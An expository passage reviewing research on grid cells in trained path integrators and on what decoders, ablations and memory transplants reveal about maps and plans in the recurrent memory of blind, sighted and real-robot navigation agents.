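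Schaeffer and colleagues argued that the researchers had in effect produced the grid pattern through their choice of training targets. Real place cells have no negative surround, and they vary in size and in their number of patches. When the targets varied in the same way, the networks still tracked position well but the grid-like units disappeared.

Much of this agreed with an earlier theory by Sorscher, Mel and colleagues (2019), *A unified theory for the origin of grid cells*, which used the mathematics of pattern formation to explain how such networks develop grids. The expanded version, *A unified theory for the computational and mechanistic origins of grid cells* (Neuron, 2023), gives two conditions for hexagonal grids: targets with a negative surround and activities that cannot fall below zero. Replying to the criticism in *When and why grid cells appear or not in trained path integrators*,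 Sorscher, Mel and colleagues (2022) argued that the new simulations had produced grids in exactly the cases where the theory predicted them.

In *Disentangling Fact from Grid Cell Fiction in Trained Deep Path Integrators*, Schaeffer, Khona and colleagues (2023) argued in response that a theory of this kind describes the targets and explains little about path integration. Their best evidence came from Sorscher and colleagues, on the other side of the debate, who had shown that networks with no velocity input, which cannot path integrate, also develop grids when trained on these targets. Schaeffer and colleagues also found that networks within the range of settings favoured by the theory developed grids only occasionally, and that preventing negative activities produced square lattices as well as hexagonal ones.

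They also examined new code from Sorscher's group, which trained a network similar to Banino and colleagues' on Gaussian targets and produced square lattices. Reducing or removing dropout eliminated the lattices but left path integration as accurate as before. On this evidence, the broad claim that learning to path integrate is enough to produce grid cells is wrong. Sorscher and colleagues' theory is a better guide to when grids can appear, but it does not reliably predict which networks will develop them.

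### Later explanations

Other researchers have obtained grids by constraining the memory instead of shaping the target. *Emergence of Grid-like Representations by Training Recurrent Networks with Conformal Normalization* (2023) rescales the velocity input so that a small step across the floor, whatever its direction, moves the memory state by a proportional amount. Hexagonal patterns then appear in several types of recurrent network.

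Dorrell and Whittington give path integration a larger role than the 2022 critique might suggest. If a network only has to encode position efficiently, many versions of the problem favour place cells. Targets with a negative surround produce hexagonal maps without path integration, but the lattices fall into two groups rotated 30 degrees apart, which nobody has observed in animals. Adding path integration aligns them. Models produce several modules when they also have to encode position in a form that a non-linear decoder can read. They conclude that path integration, this kind of encoding and biological limits on activity can together explain most of the pattern, although cells tuned to both a grid and a heading remain hard to explain.

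An eLife reviewer objected that *If Grid Cells are the Answer, What is the Question?* did not separate two uses of these models clearly enough. Researchers can assume the biological constraints and test whether a proposed function leads to grid cells, or assume the function and search for the constraints that lead to them. If researchers adjust both until grid cells appear, the resulting model is weak evidence for either.

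### What a rate map can show

Grid-like maps do not require a navigation task. Li, Deng and Wang (2020), in *Grid Cells Are Ubiquitous in Neural Networks*, reported grid-like behaviour in networks without recurrence that performed non-spatial tasks. Smoothness alone can produce a fairly high grid score. When Schaeffer and colleagues blurred random noise and removed the negative values, the resulting maps generally scored higher than those of networks trained on Gaussian targets. Banino and colleagues scattered patches and analysed untrained networks, which are useful controls but do not replace a comparison with noise as smooth as the trained maps.

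Even a clear, stable patch may have little to do with place. The table below splits the visits from the six-bin room by the direction the agent was facing:

| Bin | Average facing east | Average facing west |
|---|---|---|
| North-west | 0.9 | 0 |
| North-middle | 0.9 | no visits |
| North-east | 0.9 | 0 |
| South-west | no visits | 0 |
| South-middle | 0.9 | 0 |
| South-east | no visits | 0 |

A unit that is active whenever the agent faces east can seem to respond to places along the north wall if the agent usually walks east there and west along the south wall. A unit that responds to speed can also seem to respond to place if the agent always slows down at the same corner. In Cueva and Wei's network, the example grid-like units also responded clearly to speed, and their tuning to heading ranged from weak to strong.

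Each alternative calls for its own control:

| What the unit may follow | Control |
|---|---|
| Heading | Draw separate maps for each heading and compare bins that the agent crossed in several directions |
| Speed | Compare slow and fast visits to the same bin |
| A wall | Move the wall or change the size of the room, and see whether the patch moves too |
| A habitual route | Replay varied paths that cover the floor evenly, with different starting points and approaches |
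| Smooth noise | Score equally smooth random maps in the same way |

Banino and colleagues covered part of this list. Their simulated rat visited the whole arena, and they measured each unit's tuning to heading by drawing an arrow in each direction, as long as the unit's average activity for that heading, and adding the arrows up. For walls they used a border score, (b − c)/(b + c), where b is the average activity near one wall and c is the average away from all walls. A unit can score high either because it detects the wall or because it stores a position next to it, so moving the wall is the better test. In Cueva and Wei's network, the walls also affected the memory as a whole. Reaching a wall changed the pattern of movement, and the network used this change to correct its accumulated position error.

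When several factors vary together, researchers can fit one model that predicts a unit's activity from position, heading, speed and distance to the walls, then check on new episodes whether the predictions get worse without position. If they do, the unit carries information about place that the other measurements do not supply. This test does not show whether the agent uses that information. *The Principle of Isomorphism* (2025), a theory of grid-cell activity, cites a 2023 iScience study that attributed path integration in virtual agents to a group of cells other than the grid cells. A rate map describes only one unit at a time, so it can miss a position, or a whole occupancy map, that a decoder could read from many units together.

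## Maps in the memory of blind agents

Banino and colleagues trained a network to report its position, then found spatial patterns in its units. In 2023, Wijmans and colleagues instead rewarded agents only for reaching a goal, gave them no vision, and looked for a map of the house in the agents' memory.

### What the agents sense and store

At each step the agent receives its position and heading relative to where it started, the goal's coordinates in the same frame, and its last action. Within half a metre of the goal, it also receives the distance to the goal, because without this input the agents did not reliably learn when to stop. It has no camera or touch sensor. The position and heading readings contain no errors, so the agent does not have to integrate its own movements. Wijmans and colleagues left open whether it develops grid-like units.

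The memory is a stack of three LSTM layers (long short-term memory, a recurrent design older than the GRU). Each layer carries two vectors from step to step:

c_t = f_t ⊙ c_{t−1} + i_t ⊙ g_t

h_t = o_t ⊙ tanh(c_t)

The symbol ⊙ multiplies two vectors entry by entry, g_t is a newly computed candidate, and f_t, i_t and o_t are gates with values between 0 and 1. An entry of c keeps its value while its gate f stays near 1 and its gate i near 0. Both vectors have 512 entries, so the whole memory state has 3 × 2 × 512 = 3,072 units.

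Wijmans and colleagues trained the agents for about 2 billion steps in 483 scanned buildings. The reward was the progress along the shortest walkable path, minus 0.001 per step, plus 2.5 for stopping at the goal. They then tested the agents on 1,008 episodes in 18 buildings the agents had never entered. The goals were 1.2 to 30 metres away, and every shortest path was at least 10% longer than the straight line, so that walking straight ahead would not be enough.

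The agents reached the goal in 95.1% of episodes, with an SPL of 62.9. Among successful episodes, the SPL was about 66, so a typical route was roughly 50% longer than the shortest one. Much of the extra length came from following walls and entering dead ends.

### Why blindness isolates memory

The household agents' memory could reveal a target just because the camera was showing it. A blind agent's observations contain nothing about walls or furniture. The agent can learn that a wall exists only by trying to walk through it, and after it moves on, its memory state is the only part of the agent that can retain that experience.

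Because the agents were tested in unfamiliar buildings, their weights could hold general patterns of architecture from training, but not the floor plans of those buildings. Wijmans and colleagues showed that weights can store a floor plan if an agent trains in only one building. They trained blind agents in a single building each, using coordinates fixed to that building, and those agents took almost perfect shortest paths (an SPL of 99) without following walls.

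### Detecting collisions

To follow a wall without a touch sensor, the agent has to work out when it has hit something. Suppose it stands at (2.00, 1.00), faces north and moves forward. If the way is clear, its next position reading is (2.00, 1.25). If a wall blocks it completely, the reading stays at (2.00, 1.00). The agent can't detect a collision from either reading alone, so it must compare the new position with the previous one.

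Wijmans and colleagues trained a linear decoder to predict from the memory state whether the last action had caused a collision. It was right 98% of the time in buildings that were new to both the agent and the decoder. They then retrained it with an increasing penalty on the size of its weights, which pushes the weights of unneeded units towards zero, and kept the units with the largest remaining weights. Ten of the 3,072 units were enough for 96% accuracy.

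These few units form a very small memory subspace, and ablating them would test whether the agent relies on them to follow walls. Other units may carry the same information, because the penalty tends to select a small sufficient set and leave out duplicates. Interpreting the accuracy also requires knowing how often collisions happen, as with target visibility in the household agents. Decoding a collision from the previous step tests memory over only one step, whereas a map would have to last much longer.

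### How far back the memory reaches

To measure how much of the past the agents use, Wijmans and colleagues let them act on only the last k steps. At every step they started from an empty memory and fed in the k most recent observations:

h_t^(k) = f(… f(f(0, o_{t−k+1}), o_{t−k+2}) …, o_t)

The agents' scores kept rising until k was about 1,000, so the agents needed more than recent events. The detours the researchers later measured averaged 101 steps and 8.23 metres. At that rate, 1,000 steps cover about 80 metres.

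Unlike a decoder, this test shows that the agent uses something from its distant past, but it does not show what. It could be a floor plan or a single fact, such as "keep the wall on the left", stored long ago and still in use. The cut does not affect episodes shorter than k steps, so the evidence for the longest spans comes only from long episodes, in which the agents were presumably having trouble.

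Erasing the earlier memory may also do harm by leaving the agent in an abnormal memory state. Suppose an agent has walked away from the goal for 50 steps to get around a long wall. With k = 30, its memory state is that of an agent that started partway along the wall and headed the wrong way for no apparent reason. An agent starting there would probably have tried the direct route first, so such a history would have been rare in training. Some of the loss at small k could therefore come from the abnormal state rather than from missing information.

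Wijmans and colleagues checked this by training agents with a fixed memory budget from the start. These agents did better than the ones whose memory was cut after training, which suggests that the cut itself disturbs agents somewhat. But their scores also tended to rise with the budget, so a longer memory is useful even to agents that have adapted to a short one. The check stops at 256 steps because training with a budget of 128 already takes 128 times as much computation. The rise was also uneven, perhaps because of side effects of the training method. The figure of 1,000 steps therefore comes from the cruder test of cutting memory after training, and is better taken as an order of magnitude.

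### Transplanting the memory into a second agent

The best-known experiment of the study is a memory transplant:

1. The first agent walks from a start S to a goal T in an unfamiliar building.
2. The researchers copy its final memory state.
3. They place a second agent, with the same design and the same senses, at S and give it the copy as its initial memory state.
4. The second agent navigates to T.

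The second agent learns to use such copies in its own separate training. This training does not affect the first agent, so the first agent is not rewarded for storing information that would help a successor.

The second agent reached an SPL of 85.0, compared with 62.9 for the first. Wijmans and colleagues point out that the best sighted agents known to them scored 84 on this task, and say that the memories are "as valuable as having vision". The comparison slightly favors the blind agent, because the sighted agents were seeing the building for the first time, while the second agent benefited from an earlier visit.

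Only part of the 22-point gain in SPL comes from what was in the memory. Wijmans and colleagues trained two more sets of second agents as controls. One set started with an empty memory. The other started with the memory of a network with random weights that the researchers had moved along the first agent's path. The two controls performed about equally well, and the agents given the trained memory beat both by about 13 points of SPL and 4 points of success rate. The controls must therefore have scored about 72 SPL, some 9 points more than the first agent, without any useful memories.

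| Agent | SPL |
|---|---|
| First agent, all episodes | 62.9 |
| First agent, only the episodes it completed | about 66 |
| Second agent, empty or untrained memory | about 72 |
| Second agent, trained memory | 85.0 |

The second row accounts for about 3 of those 9 points. The researchers dropped the 5% of episodes in which the first agent never arrived, because these had no final memory to transplant. They count as zeros in the first agent's score and are absent from the second agent's. The source of the other 6 or so points is less clear. The second agent starts with the heading that the first one had on arrival, but Wijmans and colleagues consider this uninformative for the route from S to T. Differences between the two rounds of training may matter more. The fairer estimate of the transplanted contents' effect is 13 points, which is still large.

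The second agent was trained at length to interpret its predecessor's memory, whereas the simulated drone of Conrad and colleagues had no training in reading transplants. The second agent is therefore something like a very powerful decoder that outputs a route, and its success does not show that the first agent would use the information in the same way.

### The way back, and shortcuts

A memory could help a second agent along the same route even if it were only a list of moves with the worst mistakes removed, rather than a map. To test this, Wijmans and colleagues also placed second agents at T and sent them back to S. The transplanted memory was just as useful in this direction, within the margin of error. A list of moves would have to be reversed first, so the result counts against that explanation. It doesn't rule out a list of visited positions, which would work equally well in both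 directions.

The paths themselves provide more detail. Wijmans and colleagues marked by hand the detours in 216 of the first agents' episodes, counting any stretch that roughly formed a loop. They found at least one detour in 62% of these episodes. To measure whether the second agent skipped such loops, they used the average distance from each point on one path to the nearest point on the other:

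D(A, B) = (1/|A|) Σ_a min_b dist(a, b)

detour removal = D(first, second) − D(second, first)

For example, suppose the first path has 20 points, 4 of them in a side room about 2 metres from the second path, and the two paths otherwise coincide. D(first, second) is then (4 × 2)/20 = 0.4 metres. D(second, first) is zero because every point of the second path lies on the first. The detour removal is therefore 0.4.

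| Memory given to the second agent | Removal, S to T | Removal, T to S |
|---|---|---|
| Empty | 0.21 | 0.21 |
| Untrained | 0.23 | 0.25 |
| Trained | 0.52 | 0.51 |

Much of the gain therefore comes from skipping wasted loops. The second agent also crossed floor the first had never visited. In episodes where the first agent's SPL was below average, points on the second agent's path lay an average of 0.32 metres from the nearest point on the first agent's path, and 0.55 metres on the way back. Wijmans and colleagues take this as evidence that the second agent can use the memory to make inferences about unexplored space, for example to cut across a room whose sides the first agent had followed.

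This part of the evidence is weaker. A distance of 0.32 metres is little more than one forward step of 0.25 metres, and the researchers compare it with zero, the value for identical paths. Two agents that move in fixed steps and 10-degree turns would almost never take identical paths, whatever they remembered. The distance for second agents with an empty memory would be a better baseline.

In a harder version of the test, the second agent received no position or heading readings and had to rely on the transplanted memory and its last action. It needed an extra reward during training for turning the right way. It still often reached the goal over distances of up to about 5 metres. The way back was easier because an agent that has just arrived at T can make progress by turning round and walking straight ahead.

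### Decoding a floor plan

Wijmans and colleagues also trained a decoder to turn the memory state into an occupancy map, a top-down grid that marks each cell as free or blocked. The map is allocentric, meaning its frame stays fixed in the building and does not turn with the agent. The decoder only had to predict cells within 2.5 metres of places the agent had visited.

They scored the maps by intersection over union, which divides the number of cells that the predicted and true areas share by the number of cells that belong to either:

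IoU = |P ∩ T| / |P ∪ T|

If the decoder marks 10 cells as free, 10 cells are actually free, and 5 cells are in both sets, the score is 5/15, or 33%. The measure is strict, since finding half of the free cells in this example gives a score of only a third.

In 5,000 episodes in unfamiliar buildings, the average overlap between the predicted and true areas was 32.5% for trained agents and 12.5% for the untrained control. If the two areas are about the same size, the decoder got roughly half of the area right for trained agents and a little over a fifth for the control. In one example, the agent had walked close to a single wall, and the decoder drew a second wall parallel to it, as in a corridor.

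The agent never touched that second wall. The decoder is a large non-linear network trained on many floor plans, and it had evidently learned what corridors look like. Wijmans and colleagues acknowledge that the memory is necessary but not sufficient for such predictions. The untrained control partly addresses this problem, because the same kind of decoder had the same opportunity to learn about corridors from it and did much worse.

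Decoding a floor plan from an agent's memory does not settle whether the agent stores a map or a record of its path. Everywhere the agent has walked is free floor, so a good decoder could produce a plausible floor plan from the path alone. A stronger control would give the decoder the agent's exact path instead of its memory state. If the resulting maps were just as good, the decoding results would not justify calling the memory a map.

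Wijmans and colleagues use "map" for any spatial representation that supports behaviour such as taking shortcuts. They do not claim to have found a cognitive map in the strict neuroscientific sense, which involves place cells and grid cells and requires the animal to find its way without being told where it starts. They also do not claim to know how the network builds or stores its representation. When Georgia Tech announced that the paper had won one of four outstanding paper awards at the 2023 International Conference on Learning Representations, Wijmans said the result showed that their hypothesis was true, "or at the very least along the right direction."

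### Forgetting detours

If the memory held a complete record of the path, a decoder should recover all parts of it about equally well. Wijmans and colleagues trained separate decoders to predict where the agent had been k steps earlier, one for each k up to 256. Predictions of the agent's position 100 steps earlier were off by 1.0 metre on average, compared with 3.2 metres for decoders given the memory state from an unrelated episode.

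The decoders did much worse on positions along a detour. In the example the researchers show, another decoder, which marked all the places visited so far on a top-down grid, was also less confident about the part of the path inside a detour. They concluded that the agent forgets its detours and that its map selectively keeps what helps it reach the goal.

The first of these results is scored by relative error, which divides the size of the mistake by the distance between the past position and the present one. This complicates the comparison a little. A mistake of half a metre counts as 0.1 for a place 5 metres away and 0.5 for a place 1 metre away. An agent that has just come back from a detour is still close to most of it, so detours could score badly even if the agent remembered them as well as the rest of its path.

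The transplant results are consistent with the agent forgetting dead ends. A second agent that receives a memory without the dead ends has no reason to visit them, which may be part of why it skips so many loops. But forgetting a dead end makes sense only if the agent doesn't risk entering it again. Wijmans and colleagues reset the memory after every episode, so their agents had little use for a lasting record of dead ends.

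Decoders were less successful at predicting the agent's future positions. They did better than chance 10 steps ahead, but over longer spans they failed whenever the agent later had to turn back. This is expected, because an agent whose memory showed that it would have to turn back would not have gone that way.

### Agents with depth vision

Wijmans and colleagues then looked for maps in an agent that can see. They used an existing agent with a depth camera, which measures the distance to each visible surface, along with the usual position and heading readings. They couldn't run the transplant experiment because this agent already navigated almost perfectly, leaving a second agent no room to improve. They could still decode maps, and they scored the results in two ways. One of the scores, balanced accuracy, averages the share of free cells and the share of blocked cells that the decoder gets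 right.

| Score | Trained sighted agent | Untrained control |
|---|---|---|
| Overlap (IoU) | 40.1% | 42.9% |
| Balanced accuracy | 61.8% | 53.1% |

By overlap, a network with random weights holds a slightly better map than the trained agent. By balanced accuracy, the trained agent is ahead. An invented region of 100 cells, 40 of them free, shows how the two scores can disagree:

| Decoder | Overlap | Balanced accuracy |
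|---|---|---|
| Marks every cell as free | 40/100 = 40% | (100% + 0%)/2 = 50% |
| Finds 20 of the 40 free cells and wrongly marks 12 blocked ones as free | 20/52 = 38% | (50% + 80%)/2 = 65% |

The first decoder has no information about the layout but scores higher on overlap. The untrained control's balanced accuracy of 53.1% is close to the 50% that such a decoder would get, so the control's high overlap may mean very little. If so, the trained agent's memory does contain some layout information, though not much that this decoder could extract. Wijmans and colleagues were more cautious and found no convincing evidence either way. They added that a sighted agent might store something sparser than a floor plan, such as a graph of connected places, and rely on its camera for the details.

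Wijmans and colleagues present their findings as an explanation of why navigation agents without a mapping module work so well. But almost all such agents have cameras, and the study leaves open whether the explanation applies to them. The overlap scores of the blind and sighted agents also can't be compared directly, because the researchers tested them in different sets of buildings.

They conjecture that agents learn to build maps only if the task has no easier solution. A sighted agent can get by with steering around whatever is in view, but a blind one has to remember where the walls are or keep bumping into them.

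### Looking for maps in sighted agents since then

*Learning with a Mole* (Bono, Antsfeld and colleagues, 2023) gives a more detailed argument for the same idea. Suppose an agent has walked round a pillar and is now about to collide with it. Training corrects the action, and the agent can learn either to avoid obstacles in the current image or to consult a stored map of obstacles seen earlier. Bono and colleagues expect training to favour the first, because it requires no storage beyond the present step and memory tends to discard what the policy no longer needs. The second also requires the training signal to travel back through many steps to when the pillar came into view, and such signals tend to fade on the way.

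Their remedy was to train a sighted agent together with blind auxiliary agents. The sighted agent walks through a building and builds up its memory in a GRU. Every 3 metres, the blind agents receive a copy of that memory and have to reach points 3 to 5 metres away with no images of their own. The method resembles the memory transplant of Wijmans and colleagues, but here the training signal flows back from the blind agents into the sighted one, which therefore learns to store what the blind agents need.

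Bono and colleagues then trained decoders to draw maps from the memories of four sighted agents. These maps were egocentric, with the agent at the centre, and covered only what the agent had observed. Besides the overlap, the researchers measured how often a route planner using the decoded map could find a path to points that were actually reachable.

| Training | Success rate of the agent | Overlap of the decoded map | Planner's success on the map |
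|---|---|---|---|
| Reward only | 89.6% | 31.0% | 37.9% |
| Imitating shortest paths, memory cleared between path segments | 90.3% | 25.5% | 45.2% |
| Imitating shortest paths, memory carried over | 94.2% | 11.9% | 13.2% |
| Imitation plus blind auxiliary agents | 95.5% | 19.8% | 66.5% |

The agent with the second-best success rate had by far the worst map, which would be hard to explain if sighted agents navigated well because they had a readable map. The overlap is also a poor guide to how useful a map is. The memory trained with blind helpers gave a less exact outline of the free space than the one trained by reward alone, but it was far more useful to a planner, presumably because planning depends more on correctly placed doorways than on accurate walls. Without an untrained control, however, these numbers can't show how much of each map came from training. The sighted agents of Wijmans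 and colleagues presented the same problem.

A rival explanation is that ordinary recurrent networks are bad at combining views. When an agent moves, everything it has seen changes place relative to its body. A chair 2 metres ahead is 2 metres to the right after a left turn of 90 degrees. To keep an egocentric map up to date, the network has to apply the same rotation and shift to every stored point p at each step:

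p′ = R p + t

R is the rotation and t is the shift. The blind agents of Wijmans and colleagues did not have this problem because their position readings were already in a fixed frame, so they could store a collision at the coordinates where it happened.

Yang, Frivik and colleagues (2025), in *Spatially-Enhanced Recurrent Memory for Long-Range Mapless Navigation via End-to-End Reinforcement Learning*, tested several recurrent designs, including the LSTM and the GRU, and found that they remembered sequences well but were poor at aligning observations made from different viewpoints. A modified recurrent unit meant to learn these transformations improved navigation performance by 23.5% overall compared with existing recurrent networks. They also cite the blind-agent study as showing that maps can be decoded only from agents with touch sensors and not from agents with vision. This overstates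 the study's findings, because the blind agents had no touch sensor and the result for vision was inconclusive.

The two explanations are compatible, and each has some support. When Bono and colleagues changed only the training of an ordinary GRU, the decoded maps became much more useful for planning, so a lack of incentive must be part of the cause. The gain from the modified unit suggests that a lack of ability also contributes, though better navigation is only indirect evidence of what the memory holds. Decoding maps from the standard and modified units after identical training, with an untrained control for each, would test the second explanation more directly. Researchers have also recovered information about a real building's layout from the memory of a sighted robot, so vision does not rule out a readable map.

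## Motion, layout and plans in the memory of a real robot

The Doom, household and blind agents moved through simulated spaces, where a command to move forward takes effect at once. A physical robot has mass, its motors respond with a delay and its wheels can slip, so its memory may have to track the robot's motion as well as the building. In *Reasoning in visual navigation of end-to-end trained agents* (2025), Janny, Poirier and colleagues trained an agent in simulation, put it on a real robot and studied its behaviour and memory over 262 navigation episodes.

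The agent's memory is a two-layer GRU. *Out of the box robot navigation and spatial AI*, a plain account by NAVER LABS Europe, which ran the study, describes the robot's sensors. The robot has a forward-facing colour camera and four depth cameras. It combines the depth readings into a scan of the distance to the nearest obstacle in each direction. It also has odometry, a running estimate of how far it has moved. At each step the agent picks one of 28 combinations of forward speed and turning speed.

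Janny and colleagues ran some of their tests on the robot and others in simulation:

| Test | Where it ran |
|---|---|
| Success with and without realistic motion in training | Robot |
| Disturbing the dynamics or the odometry | Simulation |
| Decoding an occupancy map from memory | Robot and simulation |
| Setting the memory to zero | Robot |
| Decoding future positions from memory | Simulation |
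| Following the value estimate through one episode | Robot |
| Comparing decisions with those of an expert planner | Robot |

### Training with realistic motion

Most simulators for navigation research leave out the robot's mechanics. When the agent chooses "move forward", the simulator places it directly at the new position. In *Learning to navigate efficiently and precisely in real environments*, Bono, Poirier and colleagues (2024) measured how the real robot responds to commands and added a model of its inertia, friction and motor response to the simulator. Janny and colleagues adopted this approach.

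On the physical robot, the agent trained with realistic motion reached its goal in 92.5% of episodes, compared with 10% for an agent trained without it.

Earlier results did not point to such a large gap. In *An in-depth experimental study of sensor usage and visual reasoning of robots*, Sadek, Bono and colleagues (2021) put agents trained with teleport-style moves on a small robot in two buildings. Their best agent, which had also trained on scans of the same buildings, succeeded in 91% of 11 episodes in a furnished castle and in all 10 episodes in a modern office. But standard navigation software carried out each step on that robot, so the agent never had to control its speed. Janny and colleagues' agent sets the speeds itself, and it can hit a door frame if it misjudges how the robot will brake.

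Sadek and colleagues found a hint that motion matters. When they added noise to the simulator, most kinds of camera noise had little effect on performance, but noise in the movements sometimes reduced it at least as much as running in the real building did.

They also drew saliency maps for the robot's camera. When cardboard boxes blocked the way, the depth image influenced the action most as the robot steered around them. Its influence was much smaller when the same boxes were off to the side. They did not examine what the GRU stored.

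The later agent relies on a different sensor. According to NAVER LABS Europe, it learned to ignore the colour camera completely and use the scan, which looks almost the same in simulation and reality. When the researchers forced an agent to use the camera, it still navigated very well in simulation, but its performance on the robot fell to zero. This robot's memory is therefore built mostly from distances and its own motion, not from how rooms look.

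The comparison between 92.5% and 10% shows how much the realistic training helped, but not what the agent learned from it. The agent could have learned to anticipate its own motion, or just to drive more cautiously.

### Prediction and correction

Engineers have long tracked moving vehicles with the Kalman filter, which alternates between predicting the vehicle's position and correcting the prediction with a sensor reading. In one dimension, the prediction is

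x̂⁻ = x̂ + vΔt

P⁻ = P + Q

Here x̂ is the estimated position, v is the commanded speed and Δt is the duration of the step. P is the variance of the estimate, and Q is the variance that imperfect motion adds. The correction then uses a reading z with variance R:

K = P⁻ / (P⁻ + R)

x̂ = x̂⁻ + K(z − x̂⁻)

P = (1 − K)P⁻

The gain K lies between 0 and 1 and sets how far the estimate moves towards the reading.

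Suppose the estimate is 2.0 metres with a variance of 0.01 (a typical error of 10 centimetres). The robot drives at 1 metre per second for half a second, so the predicted position is 2.5 metres. The motion adds a variance of 0.03, for a total of 0.04 (a typical error of 20 centimetres). The odometry then gives 2.3 metres with a variance of 0.01. The gain is 0.04/0.05 = 0.8, and the corrected estimate is 2.5 − 0.8 × 0.2 = 2.34 metres. Its variance is 0.008 (a typical error of about 9 centimetres), smaller than that of either source alone. If the odometry were much poorer, with a variance of 0.12, the gain would be 0.25 and the estimate would stay closer to the prediction, at 2.45 metres.

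A GRU's gate is suited to this correction, which can be rewritten as (1 − K)x̂⁻ + Kz, the same form as the GRU's blend of an old value with a new candidate. Training won't necessarily use the gate this way, and a learned version could be spread over hundreds of units, with no single unit holding a position.

### Disturbing the motion or the odometry

The Kalman filter also suggests how to test for a learned equivalent. If the prediction is wrong by b and the reading is wrong by d, the corrected estimate is wrong by

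e = (1 − K)b + Kd

Here is the error that remains after one correction, with a disturbance of 20 centimetres in either source:

| Gain K | Prediction off by 20 cm | Odometry off by 20 cm |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (prediction only) | 20 cm | 0 cm |
| 0.25 | 15 cm | 5 cm |
| 0.8 | 4 cm | 16 cm |
| 1 (odometry only) | 0 cm | 20 cm |

When the robot no longer responds to commands as it did in training, performance should drop more for an agent that relies mostly on prediction than for one that relies only on its sensors, because the latter makes no predictions that could be wrong.

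In simulation, Janny and colleagues disturbed either the robot's dynamics or its odometry by similar amounts and compared the resulting drops in success. They concluded that the agent had learned to predict its next position from its last action, using a model of the robot's dynamics acquired through reward alone, and then to correct that prediction using its sensors.

This is stronger evidence than a decoder would provide because it shows that the agent's behaviour depends on both sources. However, false odometry misleads the agent without changing how the robot responds to each command, while altered dynamics change where the robot goes and so can cause a collision even if the agent predicts nothing. For example, an agent that has learned by habit to start braking one metre before a wall will hit it if the brakes become weaker. The scan also provides information about position, which can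 help the agent recover from either disturbance.

A more direct test would decode the robot's position from the memory state immediately after a disturbance, before the difference could affect the route. If the agent combines prediction and correction, the decoded position should lie between the predicted position and the odometry reading, and it should move towards the prediction as the odometry becomes less reliable during training.

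### Layout and explored areas

Janny and colleagues also trained a decoder to recover an occupancy map from the memory state, both in simulation and on the robot. They found that the memory holds elements of the scene's structure. The work on blind agents had left open whether agents with distance sensors store a readable layout, and the result on a physical robot suggests that at least some do.

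The current scan already contains the nearest walls, so decoding those cells of the map correctly is weak evidence of memory. Cells that the robot passed earlier and can no longer sense are a better test, and the useful baseline is a decoder that receives only the current scan.

Janny and colleagues based their claim about areas that the robot has already explored on an ablation in which they set the memory to zero on the real robot. They did not report a decoder for these areas.

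Zeroing the memory tests what the agent uses, but it removes everything at once, including the robot's estimate of its own speed, its memory of obstacles that have gone out of view and any record of failed routes. Some of these losses should last longer than others. The agent can estimate its speed again within a few steps, but it can't recover the position of a dead end without going back there. A robot that wobbles briefly after the reset has probably lost track of its motion, while one that drives back into a corridor it has just left has probably lost its record of where it had been.

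As with the blind agents, some of the harm could come from the abnormal memory state, because the robot normally has an empty memory only when it is standing still.

*Remember Where You Walk* (Magnus, Bohlinger and colleagues, 2026) provides newer evidence on whether ordinary memories retain an explored layout. The researchers trained a four-legged robot to explore simulated 10-by-10-metre mazes for 70 seconds, without a goal. They compared an LSTM, the modified recurrent unit of Yang and colleagues, two networks that receive only the last ten observations, and their own design, which stores information in a grid laid out like the floor.

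The grid has 50 by 50 cells, each with three numbers. At each step, the network updates only the 5 by 5 cells around the robot's estimated position:

L̃_t = L_{t−1} ⊙ F_t + U_t

L_t = L̃_t / (max(L̃_t) + 0.02)

L is the content of this small window, F sets how much of it to keep, and U is the new information. The cells outside the window do not change, so the record of a place stays the same until the robot returns there.

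During training, each network also had to predict which walls of the maze existed. With the grid memory, the prediction error fell from 0.33 to 0.1 over an episode, ending at less than a third of any other design's. The others predicted a few walls near the robot or drew walls where there were none. Yet all the designs explored a similar share of the maze, between 65.4% and 82.8%. A robot can therefore cover a small maze well without remembering its layout, so coverage is a poor measure of what it has stored.

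This result suggests that sighted agents may often lack a readable map because they are unable to store one, rather than because training gives them no incentive to. Training rewarded all the networks here for accurate wall predictions, and the ordinary memories still failed. However, the training may not have given them a fair chance. It used stretches of 20 steps, or about 0.4 seconds of movement, so the training signal probably could not reach back to when a distant wall was in range. The grid memory does not have to learn to keep old information, because its structure does that automatically.

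The LSTM in the comparison also had 1,000 units, while the grid held 7,500 numbers. Size alone is unlikely to explain the difference in results, since a grid with a single number per cell did about as well. A larger concern for explaining agents is that the wall predictor was trained together with the memory and shaped its contents. It is therefore not a decoder in the usual sense, and its success doesn't show that an agent would store the layout without being trained to.

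Magnus and colleagues show one run on a real robot, in an outdoor maze of 5 by 5 metres. The prediction error fell much as it had in simulation. The run tested real legs and motion but not real sensing of the walls, because the researchers computed the robot's wall readings from measurements they had made beforehand. A camera about eight metres above the maze supplied the robot's position.

### Decoding where the robot will be

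Janny and colleagues looked for plans by training decoders in simulation to predict the robot's future positions from its current memory state. *Reasoning in Visual Navigation of End-to-end Trained Agents* describes the result as "somewhat precise plans over a limited horizon". The decoders for the blind agents had a similarly limited horizon.

Part of any such prediction follows from the robot's current motion. A robot that drives down a corridor at 1 metre per second will be about half a metre further on after half a second, whatever it plans to do at the next junction. A decoder that recovers the present speed and heading can therefore predict the robot's near-future position without any information about its plans. The decoder's predictions are evidence of planning only if they are better than those of a model that receives the robot's position, speed and heading and assumes the movement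 continues unchanged.

Junctions are the best place to check whether the memory contains a plan. Suppose the corridor divides 2 metres ahead. If the decoder predicts that the robot will be in the left branch before the robot begins to turn, the memory contains enough information to determine the turn, but it still might not contain a plan. The memory may hold the direction of the goal and the fact that the left branch is open, and the decoder may have learned from many recordings that the agent goes left in such cases. The decoder would then be predicting the agent's reaction, and the agent might not choose a direction until it reached the junction.

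A decoder cannot distinguish these cases. An experimenter would have to edit the supposed plan in memory and see whether the route changes.

### The value estimate during one episode

Janny and colleagues also looked for planning on a longer scale, by examining the agent's own estimate of future reward. Their training method, proximal policy optimization (PPO), learns a value function alongside the policy:

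V_t = E[r_t + γr_{t+1} + γ²r_{t+2} + …]

Here r is the reward at each step, γ is a number slightly below 1 that makes later rewards count for less, and E is the average over what might happen next. During training, the difference between the reward the agent obtains and this estimate shows whether its actions turned out better or worse than expected.

The researchers followed the value estimate through a single episode recorded during a demonstration in a crowded building. Two routes led to the goal. The robot chose the slightly longer one, through a door, but people were blocking the door. It then took a route to the south, and the estimate dropped. When it tried to get round the obstruction by going north, it met glass panels and could not find a way through, and the estimate became negative. When the robot gave up on this route, the estimate immediately rose sharply. The robot went back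 to the blocked door, tried the other door and reached the goal, where the estimate settled at 2.5, the reward for a successful episode.

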